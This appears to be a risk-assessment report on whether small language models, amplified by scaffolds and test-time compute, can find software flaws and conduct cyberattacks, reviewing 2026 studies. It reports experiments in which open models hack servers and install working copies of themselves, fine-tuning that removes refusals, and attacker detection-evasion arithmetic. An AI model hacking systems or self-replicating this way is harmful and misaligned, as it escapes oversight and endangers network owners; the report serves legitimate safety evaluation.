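A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and looking for one can be a short or long task. A tester can give a model one function (a self-contained block of code) and ask whether it is safe, or give it a whole operating system and ask it to find any vulnerabilities. In 2026 several firms and researchers tested models in both ways on the same flaws. Their tests help show whether small models fail because each judgement is too hard or because the search is too long.

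The dispute began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found and exploited serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human help after the first instruction. Two of the best-known flaws were in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, where they had gone unnoticed for 17 and 27 years.

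Mythos also had a scaffold. The model ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, separate agents searched them in that order, and a final agent reviewed the reports. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. But Anthropic spent almost $20,000 on about a thousand runs and could not have known in advance which would succeed.

### Small models given the right function

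On the day of the announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security firm AISLE, published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026). Fort had given eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and told them where its input came from. All eight identified the flaw in a single reply, without tools. At least three were small: gpt-oss-20b (3.6 billion active parameters), Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B.

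The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, although the prompt included hints about what to consider. Only gpt-oss-120b, which is too large to count as small here, produced a full explanation. None of the three small models did, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code secure.

After a reader objected, Fort ran six models three times each on both the original FreeBSD function and the repaired one. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. gpt-oss-20b was wrong about the repaired code every time. This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that called all code vulnerable would get the same score.

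Fort acknowledged that the models had received the right code and sometimes hints, so their results were an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided search. Fort also acknowledged that the models had no tools, and did not claim that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

### Large models raise false alarms too

Much larger models also misjudge repaired code. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. Seven models ran on hosted services, and the other 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. The table shows how three of the hosted models judged 1,000 pairs.

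| Model | Flagged only the flawed version | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also got many more backwards. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards. Only three of the 68 models got at least 25% right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the backwards pairs from the correct ones. On that measure, Opus scored about 16 points, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B each scored a little over 9. The strongest small models, including Qwen3.6-27B, scored 16 to 22 points, about as well as the best hosted model, Grok 4.3. More than half of the 68 models had scores that could not be distinguished from zero.

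Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge, because some functions are dangerous only when other parts of the program use them in a certain way. Still, the gap between small and large models on this narrow question is modest, and both perform poorly.

### What happens when the model must search?

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave each model either the whole file containing a flaw or only the relevant function, and ran each test eight times. For whole-file tests, the table counts the runs that pointed to the right function, even as a secondary finding. For function-only tests, it counts the runs that at least partly identified the flaw.

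| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 7 | 8 | at least 7 |

Qwen 3.6-plus was the best of the two models that Semgrep counted as open, but it is not a small model. On the FreeBSD flaw, it found the right function in one of eight whole-file runs. When it saw only the function, six runs matched the answers of Opus and GPT-5.4, a seventh was vaguer, and one came back empty. (The other open model, DeepSeek R1, is not in the table because Semgrep's summary and detailed results disagree about it.)

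Narrowing the search reduced Opus's lead over Qwen on FreeBSD from six runs to one, which fits the view that weaker models fall behind mostly in the search. The OpenBSD results do not fit that view, because Qwen pointed to the right function in all eight whole-file runs, though only once as its main finding, while Opus never did. The test shows that searching is harder than judging, but two flaws with eight runs each are too few to rank the models reliably.

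Even the "wide" search covered only one file. The FreeBSD file has 1,653 lines, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines in 35,000 files.

A scaffold can do some of this narrowing without knowing where the flaw is. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided a file into sections (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent then examined each one. Vidoc tested only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, neither of them small, with three runs per flaw.

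In every run, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and another in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models got only part of the answer for two other flaws, in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

Vidoc's prompts and tools differed from Semgrep's, so dividing the file may not explain all of Opus's improvement. Vidoc also started with the file that contained the vulnerability and did not report how many false alarms it got. It put the cost at less than $30 per file, so scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel could cost as much as $1 million.

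### Letting software do the searching

AISLE's follow-up was much cheaper because it used weaker models. In *System Over Model* (2026), Fort described a scanner that sends every file in a project through the same steps. A model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw several times, using a text search of the whole project. The model never has to decide where to look next, so one long search becomes thousands of short, separate tasks.

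The table compares this scanner with Fort's earlier test on the FreeBSD flaw. Each figure is the number of correct results in three runs.

| Model | Flawed function alone | Repaired function alone | Scanner, flawed file | Scanner, repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b missed the flaw once but stopped reporting it in repaired code. This was an improvement without any change to the model's weights, though three runs are very few. A correct result on the repaired file means only that the scanner did not report this flaw, so it may still have raised false alarms about other code in the file.

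Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel in ten hours with gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, whose size is not public. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner's own review. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. When Fort published the results, a maintainer had confirmed one bug and was fixing it, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating a memory error that appeared to be 26 years old. When given the file containing the memory error, gpt-oss-20b found it in all three runs.

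All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees. Fort did not say what share of the 30 to 40 candidates were real, and did not report finding the older OpenBSD flaw again. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL.

### Outside tests of the scanner approach

*System Over Model, Tested* (clearbluejar, June 2026) reports that a researcher who sells training in this kind of work reran AISLE's scanner on models that fit on one consumer GPU. The scan covered the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings and gpt-oss-20b produced 21, but neither list included the flaw. The researcher read all of Gemma's findings and judged one to be a real defect, unrelated to the flaw. The gpt-oss-20b list was similarly poor.

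Missing the flaw was partly bad luck. Gemma found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and gpt-oss-20b accepted it in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. Repetition did not solve the problem of false alarms. Each model then did an extra review to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to four. Most of the remaining findings still needed checking by hand. Gemma's list did not include the target flaw, so clearbluejar supplied a correct report of it separately, and the extra review kept it all five times.

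At Gemma's original rate, the whole kernel would yield about 21,000 findings, compared with the hundreds that Fort reported. Fort used a different model, and these files handle data from the network, so a model may flag them more often than most. The difference still shows how much a human reviewer's workload can depend on the model and the code.

False alarms matter so much because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 35,000 files contain one, and a scanner catches two-thirds of those but also wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would report about 13 real flaws and 350 false ones.

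In the largest test since then, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026, *Look Here, Then Decide*) used ordinary software to pick out suspicious functions in more than 4,000 open-source projects. A model with about 4 billion parameters then ranked the functions so that reviewers could start with the most promising, but it did not give the final verdict. Stronger AI agents and people checked the findings and confirmed 187 memory flaws, counting only those that made a test program crash.

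The small model was poor at identifying flawed code on its own. It scored a flawed function above an unrelated harmless one 73% of the time, but above the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A 27-billion-parameter alternative was no better at ranking the candidates that the software had selected, and it cost about ten times as much to run.

De Wachter and colleagues also tested the system on 75 known flaws in projects where it had found nothing new.

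| Stage | Known flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Start | 75 |
| Picked out by the search software | 29 |
| Passed on to the model | 18 |
| Ranked in the project's top 25 | 16 |

A random order would have put about 11 of the 18 in the top 25, so the model added about five. The search software had left out another 57 before the model ranked anything. Better search software could therefore have added many more, while a better model could have added at most two. In the new search, the reviewers rejected about 80% of the high-scoring leads from lightly tested projects and a larger share of those from other projects.

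The approach's success also depended on the type of flaw. When De Wachter and colleagues applied it to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), all 61 leads were false. Real flaws in these contracts usually involve several functions, so a model given one function at a time cannot assess them.

### Does the system matter more than the model?

Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. Critics reply that Fort had already done the hard part by isolating the code. One commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to looking for a needle among "two pieces of straw" instead of in a haystack.

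The later tests partly address the critics' objections. A program can isolate code without knowing where the flaw is by sending every file or function to a cheap model. Small models can then contribute to a search far too long for them to manage themselves. But much of the difficulty then moves to checking the models' findings, as it did when small models had to choose among their own software repairs. This approach also works best for flaws visible within one piece of code. The subtler OpenBSD flaw remains the main gap in Fort's argument, since no small model explained it even when given the right function and a hint.

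Tests of large models support the claim about systems. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many known access-control flaws with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst. Among models given only a standard prompt, the best found 5.7 times as many as the worst. Semgrep did not single out any small models, and one of the three scaffolds was its own product.

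A scaffold that covers code systematically can also help large models, which would preserve their lead over small ones. The scaffold described in *Antaeus* (2026) raised the share of flaws found by both Claude and GPT models, compared with showing them single functions or letting them explore a project freely. When the agents explored freely, they examined only some of the functions.

Most of the participants have a commercial interest in the results. AISLE offers a system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters most. Semgrep benefits if customers believe models need conventional scanning tools, which was one of its conclusions. Vidoc sells software for checking and managing findings, and Anthropic sells access to the model whose uniqueness is in dispute. De Wachter and colleagues also work at security firms, and NVIDIA supplied their hardware.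 AISLE and clearbluejar published transcripts and code, which makes some of the results easier to check.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that even with leading models, security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. It is unclear how much more review a small model needs for each real flaw, because Fort did not publish the share of findings in the kernel scan that were real, and De Wachter and colleagues did not record the cost of their checking.

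No small model in these tests went from a whole codebase to a confirmed flaw without help from a stronger model or a person. The tests also did not have small models build working attacks, the stage where Anthropic found the largest differences between models.

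## Does weak performance on long tasks limit the hazard?

The argument that amplifying a small model adds little hazard assumes that serious harm requires long autonomous work and that extra test-time compute does not make small models capable of it. It also assumes that nobody supplies the planning a small model lacks, and that small models will not soon improve enough to do such work.

Researchers have tested these claims mostly in computer security, where they can build a target and measure how far a model gets.

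### Why live attacks are harder to retry

Repeated attempts help most when failure has no consequences. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks by whether the attacker can return to the starting point. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a live system may lock an account or block the attacker after a few failures.

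Wei and colleagues also point out that success in this field is usually obvious, because an attacker either gains access or doesn't. But that signal doesn't help an attacker halfway through a long operation judge whether the chosen route will work or whether the defenders have noticed.

When an attacker can retry, the chance of eventual success depends on the risk of detection as well as the success rate per attempt. In a simple model, each attempt succeeds with probability p, alerts the defenders and ends the attack with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability p/(p + d).

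| Success per attempt | No detection | 5% detection per attempt | 20% detection per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 71% |

A weak model eventually matches a strong one if its attempts go undetected, but if each attempt has a 20% chance of being detected, its overall chance of success is one in five, however much computation its user can buy.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security contest problems. They think a well-funded attacker working in private could afford that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay undetected on a live system. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of being detected, the attacker would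 have a 2.5% chance of making all 367 unnoticed.

Long tasks also allow fewer attempts within a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts each a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Splitting the budget this way raised leading models' scores by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many steps to make progress.

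But how often defenders notice an attack varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tested several of them against a staging copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour.

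Tests without active defenders may overstate what attackers can do. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on simulated networks without defenders, depending on the scenario. The researchers made the tests harder by adding AI agents that monitor the network, strengthen its defenses and respond to intrusions during the attack.

Detection also protects less when the attacker does not care who the victim is. If a model succeeds against 5% of targets and the rest catch it, an attacker who tries a hundred targets will still break into about five. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers targeted around 30 organisations and succeeded against a few, according to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*. That campaign used Claude Code, so it isn't evidence of what a small model could do, but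 it shows that an operation with a low success rate can still achieve something.

### How far do models get on attack ranges?

An attack range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole intrusion. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Success on the range depends heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also reported that, in spring 2026, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

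Weaker models gained less from the same token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped improving early, at what they call a capability floor. Three of the others were still making progress when they ran out of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, describes a similar change. Until late 2025, many models soon stopped benefiting from longer runs because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. Newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

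This supports the sceptical view of today's small models, if they resemble the large models of early 2025. It also suggests that the view may not stay true. If the ability to use a large budget comes with general capability, small models would gain it once they reached the level of the large models of late 2025, and the same scaffold would then help them more than it does now.

AISI has not published range results for any small model, and the open models it has tested are all large. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the range The Last Ones on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models only four months older. The longer lag on the range fits the claim that long tasks widen the gap, though AISI treats the range result as weaker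 evidence because it has few ranges.

AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters for hazard because a person with the missing skill could get a model past one hard step, but a model that cannot sustain a plan needs help throughout.

Kimi K3, the next large open model, went further, reaching step 17 on average and completing the range in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The range was built with a route to the goal, and it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing it therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended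 network once it has initial access, but is weak evidence that it could attack a well-defended one.

### Small models against easy targets

The research organisation Palisade included three models within the size limit in a shorter test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each open model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of itself there. Closed models cannot copy their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

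| Model | Gained full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 81% |

Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, a leading model from March 2026, although Opus 4.6 was far ahead of both. Qwen3.6-27B also beat the leading models of mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which succeeded in 6% and 0% of runs. The two 35B Qwen models have the same number of parameters, so the rise from 36% to 81% in the first column came from the newer generation, not size.

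The scaffold may have helped the open models. It gave the break-in to one agent and the copying to another, so the second agent started with an empty context. The closed models did both jobs in a single session. Air and colleagues do not report how the small models would have done without the split, so it is unclear how much it helped, if at all.

The targets were easy, each with one simple flaw and no defences, and the models ran on a data-centre GPU. Within those limits, the results contradict a strong form of the sceptical view that small models cannot complete a multi-stage attack by themselves.

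Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B once, with a single prompt, and let each new copy attack the next server. The chain crossed three servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes. One demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate. If each stage succeeded independently a third of the time, only about 4% of such chains would finish, which is the compounding sceptics have in mind. But compounding is much less of a limit when each copy can attack several servers. If every copy could reach more than three equally weak servers, it would produce more than one new copy on average, so the number of copies could grow even though most attempts failed. This arithmetic is not a forecast, because real networks have defenders and few machines that can run such a model.

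Other evidence on small models is more limited. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) cites Hackphyr, a 7B agent trained for network security that performed about as well as much larger commercial models. The tests were simulated, so they left out many of the malformed commands and unexpected prompts that cause problems for small models on real machines.

A scaffold can make a very large difference for larger models. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 15th of 18 models for attack capability, with a score of 13. When it connected Sonnet 5 to a purpose-built attack scaffold, the model rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points more, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen has not tested open models with this kind of scaffold. Sonnet 5 may have had abilities that the test without a scaffold did not reveal, and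 a small model may have fewer of them.

### Does serious harm need long work?

Weak performance on long tasks offers no protection against harms that require only short ones. For example, a small model can write a convincing fraudulent message in one attempt. Scaffolding adds little to this kind of harm, except perhaps by helping the user send more messages.

Other harmful work consists of many short pieces that a computer can check. Wei and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 36 tasks of this kind, security puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them in one attempt. Using eight hours on one H100 GPU, costing less than $36, they raised its success rate to over 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

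Wei and colleagues tried several ways of spending a small budget. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best, ahead of simply trying again. Allowing longer runs also helped, although the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Most of these gains depend on being able to restart, and the same budget helped much less when an attacker had only one chance.

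Sceptics can argue that solving an isolated problem harms nobody, and that someone still has to combine the solutions into a working operation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual security tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching operation or correct their own errors. Real operations can take experts weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

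Some of the individual steps are also hard. A program can divide a very long job into short ones for a small model, as it did in the search for software flaws, but an attacker must still turn a flaw into a working attack. In the joint government test, models had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3, a large open model, never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the program runs. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Since Kimi K3 failed at this step, a small model would probably fail too, even with more attempts.

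A model can still add to the hazard by doing separate steps of an attack, even if it can't link them together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, concluded in February that AI's largest role in cyberattacks was in scaling up the preparation, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An attacker who prepares more quickly can attempt more attacks, even if people carry out every later stage.

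According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, that review also stated that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Irregular has since described a group of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days, so this no longer holds for the strongest systems, though it may still hold for small models.

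### How much can a person carry?

A person can supply the plan and correct the model's mistakes. The model then needs to be reliable only between corrections. In an operation of 500 steps, a model with 99% step accuracy makes about five errors, and one with 99.9% makes one error in every two operations. If a person needs ten minutes to notice and fix each error, the weaker model needs about 50 minutes of the person's attention per operation and the stronger one about five.

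On these made-up figures, the weaker model still does nearly all the work, and one expert could run several operations in a day. Low step accuracy then limits how many operations each person can run but does not prevent them. The calculation assumes that the expert recognises every error in time, which takes skill.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes at least one incident in which attackers divided the work this way, intervening only at critical decision points, according to Briefly. AISI's test on its own platform found little difference between a researcher guiding a model and an agent working alone. Both found a route to restricted data that required five separate steps. The incident and the test both involved leading models, which need less correction than small ones.

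People without the relevant skill gain much less from a model that needs guidance. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which RAND, a research institute, gave novices and technically trained people the chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours for security challenges. The chatbots brought no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and needed a person only to deal with stalled programs.

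The chatbots left the long task to the participants, who could not complete it, while the agent did the task itself. So a small model that needs constant direction is likely to help an expert more than a novice, and the spread of attack capability to novices depends on the long-task ability that small models mostly lack. An earlier study of security tasks supports this. According to *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026), it found that Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did poorly even with human guidance, though those models are now old.

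Experts can also pass their skill to novices through software. Once an expert has built a scaffold with a sound plan and useful checks, other people can run it. Sellers on underground markets already offer packaged AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

There is a further sceptical reply: an attacker who wants help with a long task would rarely choose a small model.

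Large open models are also available and cheap to rent. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the small model runs on the attacker's own computer, where no hosting company can see it or cut it off. This advantage matters most to people who need secrecy and cannot obtain the hardware for a larger model.

### What changes after release

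Developers test the model they release, but anyone with the weights can train it further. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the worst case before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and trained the model to stop refusing and to solve security problems. They tested only gpt-oss-120b, not the 20b version, which this report counts as small.

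After the training, scores on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods, such as choosing among several proposed actions, added no more than four points. On five simulated networks, every model, including OpenAI's o3, scored 0% without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security knowledge.

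This is good evidence that specialised training cannot easily fix weak performance on long tasks in a model that its developer has already trained heavily as an agent. Qwen3.6-27B likewise gained almost nothing from further command-line training, while smaller and less heavily trained models gained a lot. Wei and colleagues improved their 32B model by training it on just 33 of its own successful runs, but too much of this training made its attempts less varied and reduced the benefit of making repeated attempts.

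New releases have improved performance on long tasks more than retraining old models has. A year after every model OpenAI tested scored zero on the company's test networks, Kimi K3 completed AISI's range once in ten attempts. The two ranges differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but a zero from 2025 is clearly a poor guide to what open models can do in 2026. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models may eventually reach the level that OpenAI classes as high risk.

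Small models surpass earlier frontier models after a lag, and they can still do harm even if larger models have improved further. Sceptics can answer that the lag gives defenders time to use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before small models can exploit them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period for such preparation. But this works only where somebody makes the repairs, and Sperisen and colleagues expect that unskilled attackers will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already.

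### Who carries the long task in biology?

In biology, a person has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so they carry out most of the long task themselves. The model answers questions and helps when something goes wrong. The length of task it can complete on its own is therefore a poor measure of the hazard, which depends more on whether its advice enables someone to do what they otherwise could not.

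Extra test-time compute seems to add little to that advice. Wallace and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among many answers did not improve accuracy on questions about practical biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This fits the earlier finding that extra attempts do not supply missing knowledge. Training the model and letting it search the web helped more, partly because the model stopped refusing, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The tests used written questions, so they do not measure how much a novice in a laboratory would gain.

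### Which tasks does amplification affect?

The table groups tasks by the features that determine whether giving a small model scaffolding and extra test-time compute changes the hazard. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence, because few of these cases have been tested directly with small models.

| Kind of task | Length | Can the attacker check progress? | Cost of a failed attempt | Who plans | Does amplifying a small model matter? |
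|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fraudulent messages | Short | Hardly | Very low | A person | Little, because one attempt is usually enough |
| Security puzzles on the attacker's own computer | Short to medium | Yes | Very low | The model | Yes, a great deal |
| Searching a large body of code for flaws | Long, but software can divide it | Partly | Low, apart from reviewing false alarms | Software and its designer | Yes, up to the limit of what reviewers can check |
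| Breaking into many weakly defended systems | Medium for each target | Mostly | Low if any victim will do | The model or a reusable scaffold | Yes, since even a low success rate does harm |
| Autonomous intrusion into one well-defended network | Long | Partly | High, because it may alert defenders | The model | Little at present, though direct tests are lacking |
| The same intrusion under an expert's direction | Long | Partly, with the expert's judgement | High | The expert | Somewhat, by saving the expert's time |
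| Harmful laboratory work | Long | Slowly, through physical results | High in time and materials | A person | Little, because knowledge and practical skill are the main limits |
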